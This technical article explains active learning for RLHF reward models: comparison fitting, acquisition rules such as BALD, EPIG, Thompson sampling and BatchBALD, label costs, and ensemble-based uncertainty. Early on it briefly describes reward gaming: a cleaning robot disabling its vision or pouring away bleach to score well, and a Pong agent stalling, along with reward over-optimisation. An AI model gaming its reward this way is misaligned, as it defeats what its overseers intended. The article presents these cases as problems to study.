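# Active learning for reward models: choosing which agent behaviour to ask humans about

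## Reward models and the cost of human judgements

Active learning for reward models is a set of methods for choosing which questions to ask people when their answers are used to train an AI system. A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts how highly a person would rate something the system does, such as a robot's movement, a stretch of play in a video game or a chatbot's answer. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements and then train the system to score well on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it played a decisive role in directing large language models towards human objectives.

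Human judgements take time and cost money, and some add almost nothing because the reward model already predicts them correctly. To avoid paying for those, an active learning system estimates which answers would be most useful and asks for them first, instead of choosing questions at random.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. At each step it finds itself in a state (where the robot stands, what lies on the floor), takes an action (grip, lift, turn) and arrives in a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a clip. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy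 to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

R(trajectory) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply these terms to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the generated answer as the action. Many methods then handle each prompt separately, with no later steps to consider.

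A video game's score can serve as the reward, but tidying a room produces no score, so a designer has to write the robot's reward by hand, and the obvious attempts go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision. If it is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because heavy use usually goes with a clean office, it can pour bleach down the drain. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may break a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the reward still omits the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else that nobody thought to list.

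People also disagree about what counts as tidy. *TidyBot* (2023), a project on household robots, starts from the observation that the proper place for an object depends on culture and individual taste. Earlier systems asked the owner to name a location for every object, which is tedious and impractical for a robot that is supposed to work by itself.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour, even when they can't demonstrate it. For example, a person can tell whether a many-jointed robot with a non-human body has done a good backflip without being able to show it how. But a person can't provide the reward at every step, because reinforcement learning may run through hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a modest number of human judgements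 to train a reward model, which supplied the reward the rest of the time.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The most common kind of judgement is a comparison. An annotator (a person, a simulated person or another model) looks at two clips or two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Each question is called a query, and its answer is called a label. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

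To get from labels to a numerical function, one has to assume something about how preferences depend on rewards. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's total score for A, summed over the steps of the clip. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have the same score, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other.

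Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the labels collected so far become as probable as possible. In practice an optimiser minimises a loss, which for a single label is

loss = −log P(the option that the annotator chose)

and which it adds up over all the labels. Suppose the model puts A ahead by 1. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31; if the annotator picks B, it is 1.31. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together.

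The choice of questions might matter because some labels push the score difference much more than others. The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference has a size of 1 minus the probability that the model had assigned to the label. If the model assigned an answer a probability of 73%, the size is 0.27 for that answer and 0.73 for the opposite one. For an answer assigned 99%, it is only 0.01, so the label has little effect even though it took the annotator the same effort. Pairs with a prediction near 50% are not necessarily the best questions. The model may lack data on such a pair, but the two clips may also be equally good, and then further labels will not separate them.

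The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons therefore can't reveal the absolute level of the reward. The formula also implies that annotators almost never err when the gap between A and B is large. Real annotators sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

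### The loop of active reward learning

Active learning is older than RLHF. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points in two clusters. A classifier trained on labels for 30 random points reached 70% accuracy. It reached 90% when the 30 points were instead chosen from those close to its dividing line, where it was least sure. The gain was smaller on real text, where the task was to separate newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Accuracy was 81% with 30 chosen labels and 73% with 30 random ones. Random selection is still the baseline against which methods of choosing are compared.

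With a reward model and an agent in place of a classifier, the procedure becomes a loop:

1. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories. At the start it is untrained and its behaviour is more or less random.
2. The system cuts clips out of the trajectories and pairs them up. These candidate queries form the pool.
3. An acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful an answer would be, gives each candidate a score.
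4. The system sends the highest scorers to the annotator.
5. The reward model is due for refitting, and an optimiser fits it to all the labels collected so far.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy on the updated reward model, and the changed policy produces the next trajectories.

The steps can run at the same time. In the 2017 experiments, the agent kept training while people answered questions, and the system evaluated ten candidate pairs for every pair it showed. The system also asked questions less often as training went on, at about half the rate once training had run twice as long. This schedule collected many labels early, when the reward model had not yet learned anything, and reserved some for situations that the agent reached only later.

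Scoring a pool is one of three ways to find a question. In pool-based active learning, the system ranks a collection of candidates and picks the best. In stream-based active learning, candidates arrive one at a time and the system decides immediately whether to ask about each one, which suits a device with little memory. In query synthesis, the system composes new questions from scratch. This gives it the most freedom, but the questions may make no sense to a person. Settles recounts a 1992 attempt to train a network on handwritten characters using synthesis, in which many of the images composed were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters. Synthesis worked much better where a laboratory experiment supplied the answers. A "robot scientist" that designed its own yeast experiments cut the cost a hundredfold compared with random experiments.

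In most work on reward models, the algorithm chooses questions from a pool, which is sometimes fixed. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a set of 92,858 comparisons between summaries that humans had already labelled. Their algorithm saw the comparisons without the labels and could reveal the labels for 4,096 of them. This is cheap because it needs no new annotators. But Gleave and Irving warned that it may understate what active learning can do, because new pairs of summaries might be more informative than any in the set.

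### What a judgement costs

The value of choosing questions well depends on how much each answer costs, and two published estimates lead to opposite conclusions.

Gleave and Irving considered a successful summarisation model that used about 100,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, those comparisons would take one person some 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, so halving their number would save two years. Christiano and colleagues needed far less labour for their Atari games. About 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, which came to some $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same training run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. At those prices, halving the number of questions saves $18, and a selection method that needs much extra computing could easily cost that much.

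The gap comes mostly from what annotators have to look at. They took three to five seconds to judge clips of one or two seconds, but to judge a summary they have to read it and compare it with its source. The assumed five minutes is probably high, though. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected preference data for language reward models, and each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At one minute per pair, the four-year estimate would fall to about ten months.

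Commercial prices are higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 and warns buyers to expect to discard a good part of the early batches. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use crowdworker costs reported in 2022 to estimate that each human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, against one or two cents for a sample that language models generate and label themselves. They then trained three open models on equal budgets of each kind. At every budget where they tried both, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Human data came out ahead only when they spent $13,000 on it, and then only on general helpfulness and for two of the three models. On summarisation it never caught up. Another language model scored the results, and in a small check it agreed with two human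 annotators roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

Where a model's judgement is good enough, labels cost a cent each, which weakens the economic case for active learning. The case still holds where only a person's judgement will do, and there people's attention is as much a limit as money. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight: how to keep a system to an objective that people can check only now and then. Ideally, their example of a cleaning robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one will do that for every training run. They proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of occasions but are evaluated on all of them. They were most interested in the active version, in which the agent can request the reward wherever it would be most useful. The 2017 experiments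 were of this kind, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did. The agent depended on the reward model's extrapolation for the rest, so the choice of which behaviour to show people matters a good deal.

### How agent behaviour differs from photographs

In an image-labelling project, the photographs exist before labelling begins, but an agent's pool of clips contains only what its policy has produced. If the tidying robot never picks up a glass, there is no clip of it handling one, and no acquisition function can select a question about it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which the agent must choose between visiting situations that look good and visiting situations that may well be bad but would give the reward model more information.

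The pool also shifts as the agent learns. Settles notes that work on active learning usually assumes a fixed pool, which is reasonable for photographs. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A language model's answers also shift during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the over-optimisation of reward models to this shift. The reward model learns from an early policy's answers but then has to score a later policy's answers, which grow less and less like the ones it learned from. The paper tests a remedy that reweights old labels and refits the reward model as the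 policy changes. Lambert's simpler advice to buyers of human data is to collect comparisons on answers from the model in training or a close relative of it.

Accurate labelling is usually the goal with photographs, but a reward model is a means to a good policy and can be wrong about many things without doing harm. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and Tschiatschek (2021) therefore selected queries that help to distinguish between the policies that might still be the best. There is no need to ask the tidying robot's owner which of two ways of smashing the vase is worse, however uncertain the reward model is about this, because no policy worth considering smashes it.

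## Rules for scoring a question

Acquisition functions are formulas that score candidate queries. The common ones come from text classification and statistics. They also apply to reward models because predicting the answer to a comparison is a classification problem with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better".

A small example brings out how the rules differ. It uses an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same task (the next section covers how to build one). This ensemble has four members, and each member gives a probability that the owner of the tidying robot will prefer clip A to clip B. There are three candidate pairs:

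- **The tied pair.** The robot shelves a book in two almost identical ways. All four members predict 0.5.
- **The disputed pair.** The robot puts a clean glass in the cupboard (A) or leaves it on the table within reach (B). The members predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05.
- **The settled pair.** The robot steers around the vase (A) or knocks it over (B). All four members predict 0.95.

The disputed pair is the best one to ask about, because either answer will be strong evidence against two of the four members. The answer on the settled pair will probably confirm what all four predict. The answer on the tied pair could go either way, but it won't favour any member over another.

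### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest rule is to ask where the prediction is least certain. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named this uncertainty sampling. They trained a program to recognise news stories on a given subject, such as bonds or the film box office, in a collection of 319,463 headlines. Each subject covered fewer than 1 headline in 200, so a random sample would contain almost none of them. The program started from three examples of the subject. It then repeatedly picked four headlines whose probability of belonging was close to 50%, looked up their labels and refitted itself. It needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

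Much of that saving probably came from the rarity of the subjects. Comparisons don't allow the same saving because neither answer is rare. Which clip is called A is arbitrary, so both answers are about equally common and a random sample contains plenty of each.

There are three usual ways to measure how uncertain a prediction is:

least confidence = 1 − P(most likely answer)

margin = P(most likely answer) − P(second most likely answer)

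entropy = −Σ P(answer) log₂ P(answer)

The system asks the questions with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers, and a 95/5 prediction has 0.29 bits.

With two possible answers, all three measures rank the queries in the same order, starting with those whose probabilities are nearest 50%. The rankings can differ when there are more than two answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one query and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. Margin ranks the first query higher because its margin is smaller (0 against 0.1), but entropy ranks the second higher because its entropy is larger (1.57 bits against 1).

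When applied to an ensemble, each of these rules uses the average of the members' predictions. That average is 0.5 for both the tied pair and the disputed pair, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. Uncertainty sampling is therefore as likely to select the book-shelving pair for labelling as the glass pair.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The tied and disputed pairs differ in the source of their uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves, and it remains however many labels one collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to the distinction.

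*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained predictor always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time. Its predictions are very uncertain, but seeing more tosses won't improve them.

In comparisons, aleatoric uncertainty can come from clips of nearly equal quality, annotators in a hurry, or differences in taste. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on the model's inputs. If one owner wants glasses in the cupboard and another wants them on the table, their answers look random when the reward model's input doesn't include who is answering. With the owner's identity as an input, the model can learn each owner's preference. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022)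 also counts missing information in the input among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

Entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, warns that choosing examples by total entropy therefore directs labelling effort to noisy inputs. A rule for choosing what to label should use only the epistemic part, which can be estimated from disagreement within an ensemble.

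### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in *Query by Committee* (1992) training several models on the same labels and asking about an input that splits them evenly between two classes. They illustrated the idea with a game in which a player looks for a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point. A player who always picks the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, gaining one bit per answer, and has 1/1,024 of the original interval left after ten questions. Ten random points leave a sixth of it on average, because more and more of them fall outside the remaining interval.

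With most models, nobody can compute the exact "middle" of all the parameter settings that fit the labels so far, but a committee drawn at random from those settings approximates it. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that two members can be enough for the error to fall exponentially with the number of queries, provided the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum. Seung and colleagues also noted that as the committee improves, its members disagree less often, so the system has to search through more and more inputs to find one that splits them.

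This theory assumes that labels contain no errors, which is unrealistic for human preferences. A candidate reward function that contradicts even one label is permanently eliminated, so a single mistaken label could eliminate the correct function. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan adapted the method to noisy labels. They sampled committee members according to each model's probability given the labels, so a contradiction made a model less probable without excluding it. When they tested this on tagging words in English sentences by part of speech, a committee of two, with no settings to tune, worked very well.

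A committee also needs a measure of disagreement. One is vote entropy, which *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* defines as the entropy of the members' votes:

vote entropy = −Σ (V(answer) / M) log₂ (V(answer) / M)

Here M is the number of members and V(answer) is the number who consider that answer the most likely. (The paper's formula also divides by a constant that depends on the size of the committee.) The disputed pair splits the votes two to two and scores 1 bit, while the settled pair scores 0. But counting votes ignores how confident the members are. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 would also score 1 bit, although the members nearly agree that both answers are equally likely.

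The variance of the predicted probabilities avoids this:

variance = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

where pₘ is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average. For the disputed pair every prediction is 0.45 away from the average, so the variance is 0.45², or 0.2025. For the near-agreement at 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.0001. Christiano and colleagues chose clip pairs by a score of this type in 2017, taking those with the largest standard deviation across an ensemble of three.

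Variance also gives a neat way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance of pₘ is the epistemic part. The total is 0.25 for both the tied and the disputed pair, but it is all aleatoric for the tied pair, while the disputed pair has 0.0475 aleatoric and 0.2025 epistemic.

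### Information gain

Another approach starts from what a label is for. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward function from hearing the answer:

information gain = H(parameters) − expected H(parameters, once the answer is in)

H is the entropy of the probability distribution over the reward model's possible parameter settings. Computing this directly is infeasible for a large model because, with 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the system would have to refit that distribution 20,000 times to choose one question.

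Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got around this by turning the formula over. On average, what the answer reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal about the answer. The second quantity requires no refitting, only the members' current predictions:

information gain = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pₘ)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). In words, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The score is high when the ensemble as a whole is unsure but each member is sure of its own answer. Houlsby and colleagues called this Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

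For the disputed pair, the average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own prediction, 0.95 or 0.05, has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the difference is 0.71 bits. The difference is 0 for both the tied pair (1 − 1) and the settled pair (0.29 − 0.29).

| Rule | Tied pair | Disputed pair | Settled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
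| Least confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Margin (smallest first) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Vote entropy (bits) | no clear votes | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Variance and information gain agree here, but they don't always. Suppose the members predict 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 for one pair, and 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 and 0.85 for another. The variance is about twice as high for the first pair (0.010 against 0.005), while the information gain is about twice as high for the second (0.057 bits against 0.029). Near certainty, a modest difference in probability is a large difference in odds. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, while 0.85 means less than 6 to 1. If the human gives the less likely answer, it is strong evidence against the members that predicted 0.99. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke,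 2019) applied both rules, along with entropy and least confidence, to clip comparisons.

BALD seems defensible as a rule for choosing questions, although Wimmer and colleagues criticise how it measures ignorance. It gives a full bit to an ensemble split equally between certain yes and certain no, but only 0.28 bits to one whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a natural way to represent knowing nothing. The split ensemble's higher score makes sense for choosing questions because one answer settles which half is right, whereas it only shifts the odds among members with middling predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that BALD can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but that it approximates how much information the next label will provide about the model's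 parameters.

A more damaging objection, made by Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, is that BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle later, so it can seek information about the parameters that isn't worth having. They construct a case in which labels provide unlimited information about the parameters but almost none about the region of interest. The problem gets worse as the pool grows, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs and BALD tends to select them. In one of their experiments, accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the pool. They also cite work on answering questions about images, where BALD failed to beat random selection until the researchers had removed many examples from the pool.

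Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), requires a set of target inputs on which the predictions should be good. The score of a query is

EPIG = average over target inputs of I(answer to the query; answer on the target input)

where I is the information that one answer carries about the other. A question about a freak clip scores low if its answer says little about ordinary clips. EPIG often predicted better than BALD in their tests, most clearly where much of the pool was irrelevant. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that it also beat random selection convincingly in cases where BALD did not. These were classification tasks, in which the target inputs are easy to name. For a reward model, someone has to decide which behaviour matters, and the answer changes as the policy learns.

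### Thompson sampling

Unlike the rules so far, Thompson sampling takes into account whether a clip shows good or bad behaviour. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments while it is still unclear which works better. It draws one model at random, according to how probable each is given the data, and chooses the option that this model rates highest. A treatment with a 30% chance of being the best then goes to about 30% of the patients. Once the evidence against a treatment is overwhelming, almost nobody receives it.

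With an ensemble, one draws a member at random and takes the clip it scores highest. To get a comparison, one draws a second member and takes the clip that one scores highest, drawing again if it is the same clip.

Suppose the robot's pool contains four clips. In two of them it handles a glass properly, putting it in the cupboard or leaving it on the table. In the other two it smashes a vase, on the carpet or on the tiles. All four members score both glass clips far above both vase clips. Two members score the cupboard 1 point above the table, and the other two do the reverse. They disagree more strongly about the vases, where two prefer the carpet by 3 points and two prefer the tiles by 3.

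By the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip with a lead of 1 is preferred with a probability of 73%, so comparing the glass clips has an information gain of 0.16 bits. A lead of 3 raises the probability to 95%, and comparing the vase clips has a gain of about 0.7 bits. BALD therefore picks the vase clips. Thompson sampling can only pick the glass clips, because no member gives its highest score to a vase clip.

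Information gain is used to learn the reward function everywhere, while Thompson sampling is used to find the best option while trying few bad ones. In medicine, trying a bad option harms a patient. Recorded clips show behaviour that has already happened, so a poor choice wastes only a label. The argument for Thompson sampling therefore depends on the good clips mattering more to the final policy.

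Choosing the clips with the highest predicted reward would not be a substitute for Thompson sampling. Lewis and Gale tried the equivalent, which they called relevance sampling, by labelling the headlines that their program rated most likely to be on the subject. They say this method tends to select redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves. Thompson sampling draws a member of the ensemble at random, so it can select any clip that at least one member ranks highest.

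Thompson sampling also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how informative an answer will be. It may keep selecting two excellent clips of equal quality for comparison, even though a human is equally likely to prefer either one. It also neglects bad behaviour, so the reward model may not learn exactly how bad some of it is.

### Pairs that share a clip

A pool of n clips yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 clips and 499,500 for 1,000. Scoring every pair takes far fewer evaluations than there are pairs, because each member evaluates each clip only once and the prediction for any pair then follows from a subtraction. With four members and 1,000 clips, that is 4,000 evaluations.

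Nor does anyone have to answer all those questions, because the answers overlap. The reward model assigns each clip a single score, so

r(A) − r(C) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C))

If the labels imply that A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the model predicts a preference for A over C with 88% probability even though nobody has compared the two. Putting 100 unfamiliar clips in order takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, about a tenth of the number of pairs. A model that also uses similarities between clips can order them with fewer answers.

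Houlsby and colleagues worked out how strongly any two comparisons bear on each other. Write k(A, B) for the covariance of the scores of clips A and B, which says how far learning one score shifts the estimate of the other. The covariance between the comparison of A with B and the comparison of C with D is then

k(A, C) + k(B, D) − k(A, D) − k(B, C)

If different clips have nothing in common, k is 1 for a clip with itself and 0 otherwise. The reward differences for two pairs without a shared clip then have a covariance of 0. The differences for A against B and A against C have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so their correlation is 0.5. An answer about one pair therefore changes the prediction for every other pair that includes one of its clips.

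### Choosing several questions at once

Refitting the reward model after every answer would keep annotators waiting, so in practice systems send out questions in batches. Filling a batch of b questions with the b highest scorers can make it repetitive, because queries with similar content have similar scores. If the disputed pair ranks first, a pair of clips recorded a second later probably ranks next, and ten such questions may improve the model little more than one would.

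Shared clips make this worse. Suppose one clip out of 100 is unusual, and its estimated score has a variance of 9, compared with 1 for every other clip. Suppose also that the average scores are all about equal. If the estimates are independent, the score difference has a variance of 10 for any pair with the unusual clip and 2 for any other pair. The 99 pairs with that clip then rank above the other 4,851, so every question in a batch of 50 is about the same clip.

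Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, fixed the score itself. Taking the top b amounts to adding up the individual information gains, which counts the overlap between questions several times. Their rule computes the gain from all the answers together:

joint information gain = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ h(pₘ,ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer to question i, pₘ,ᵢ is member m's prediction for it, and H(y₁, …, y_b) is the joint entropy of the b answers.

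Suppose that, in the four-member ensemble, the disputed pair has a near-duplicate with the same predictions (0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05), and a third pair divides the members differently (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05). Each pair scores 0.71 bits, so adding the scores gives 1.43 bits for any two of them. The joint gain of the disputed pair and its duplicate is only 0.88 bits. The duplicate adds 0.17 bits because it provides a check on the first answer, which may be wrong. The joint gain of the disputed pair and the third pair is the full 1.43 bits, because the two answers together can single out one of the four members.

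Comparing all possible batches would take far too long, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint gain most. They proved that this reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable joint gain. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. BatchBALD typically needed 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while top-ten BALD, which takes the ten highest BALD scores, needed 120 and 250. BatchBALD's advantage was much larger when they included every digit three times with slight noise. It still did well, while top-ten BALD did worse than random selection. Clips cut from a single agent's behaviour are likely to include many near-duplicates too.

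Most of the computation goes into the entropy of the answer patterns. Ten comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns and 100 comparisons have more than 10³⁰, so Kirsch and colleagues estimated the entropy from random samples for all but small batches. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) introduced an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

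Diversity filters are cruder and faster. The system can skip a candidate that resembles one already in the batch, or sort the highest scorers into clusters and take one from each. As an early safeguard, Lewis and Gale took half the batch from just above 50% and half from just below, so that exact duplicates could fill no more than half of it. This doesn't work for comparisons. If the model gives A a 52% chance of beating B, it gives B a 48% chance of beating A, so the same question can appear on both sides of 50%. A filter for comparisons has to treat a swapped pair as a duplicate, and it should also limit how often any one clip appears in a batch.

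## Estimating what a reward model does not know

Variance and information gain measure how far an ensemble's predictions differ. The tidying robot example took those predictions as given. In practice, someone has to build an ensemble whose members disagree where labels are lacking and agree where labels already determine the answer. If every member makes the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar clip, both scores are zero and the system never asks humans about it.

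Ideally, we would measure a reward model's uncertainty with the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reward function given the labels so far. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so the methods below approximate it. They require very different amounts of computation.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the neural network with an assumption about similarity. It treats the scores of all clips as jointly normal, with a covariance k(A, B) that the designer computes from how alike two clips are. Learning about one clip then reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. If a person scored clip A directly, with noise of variance σ², the variance of clip B's score would fall to

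k(B, B) − k(A, B)² / (k(A, A) + σ²)

Suppose k is 1 for a clip with itself and the noise variance is 0.1. If clip B closely resembles A, with k(A, B) = 0.9, its variance drops from 1 to 0.26. If k(A, B) is only 0.1, it drops to 0.99. The same principle applies to comparisons, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't follow a normal distribution, so the calculation is approximate.

The exact method needs a matrix with a row and a column for every label, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of labels. This is trivial for 60 labels, but for 100,000 the matrix has 10 billion entries and takes about 80 gigabytes.

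The estimate is only as good as k. If k compares clips pixel by pixel, the same broken glass in morning and evening light may count as two unrelated events, and the robot will ask about both. The person's answer doesn't appear in the formula above, so a surprising answer lowers the variance as much as an expected one. Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that Bayesian methods have worked for linear and Gaussian-process reward models, but few people use them with neural networks, which have too many parameters to sample easily.

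### Bootstrapped ensembles

The most common approach with neural networks is to train several of them from different random starting weights, often each on its own version of the data (the bootstrap). Gleave and Irving flipped a coin for every label and every network to give the label a weight of 2 or 0, so each network learned from about half of the labels and any two networks shared about a quarter of all the labels.

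An ensemble of ten separate models needs ten times the resources of one, which is a problem when each member is a language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate reward models built on a small Gemma model took up roughly 90 gigabytes on disk, while ten output heads on a single shared network took up 9.34 gigabytes. The ten heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

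The members of an ensemble don't necessarily differ where data are lacking. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an agent that has only seen rewards of zero. Every resampled dataset then contains only zeros, so every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Adding members doesn't fix this. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which concerns classifiers and not reward models, the predictions of heads with identical settings converged, and five heads with varied settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen with identical settings.

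### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Leaving dropout on during prediction also gives an estimate of uncertainty. Running a clip through the network 100 times, each time with different units off, gives 100 scores. Their spread can be used in place of the disagreement among an ensemble's networks, and it requires training only one network.

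The trouble is that the spread depends heavily on how often units switch off. Take a "network" with a single weight w that is off half the time, so that it predicts either w or 0. If every label is 1, the average squared error is

½ (1 − w)² + ½ (1 − 0)²

which is smallest at w = 1. Half of the predictions are then 1 and half are 0, and this remains so whether there was one label or a million. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that copying an entire dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived, and some later versions of dropout learn the switch-off rate from the data. It is still an awkward property for active learning, which relies on uncertainty falling as evidence accumulates.

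### Epistemic neural networks

To remedy this, Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that stay fixed during training. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network's output and that of a trained network, which is trained so that the sum fits the labels.

On labelled clips, the trained part learns to cancel out the fixed part. On clips unlike any labelled one, it has had no reason to learn the right correction, so the random differences between the fixed parts remain. Suppose the labels imply a score of 2 for a clip of the robot shelving a book, while no label says anything about a clip of it watering a plant:

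| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Book: fixed part | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Book: trained part | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| **Book: prediction** | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| Plant: fixed part | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Plant: trained part | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| **Plant: prediction** | **0.1** | **3.0** |

For linear models with normally distributed noise, this method draws exact samples from the posterior if each ensemble member trains on labels with random noise added. There is no such guarantee for deep networks.

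Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, made the idea cheaper by sharing almost everything between the members:

prediction(x, z) = base(x) + trained(φ(x), z) + fixed(φ(x), z)

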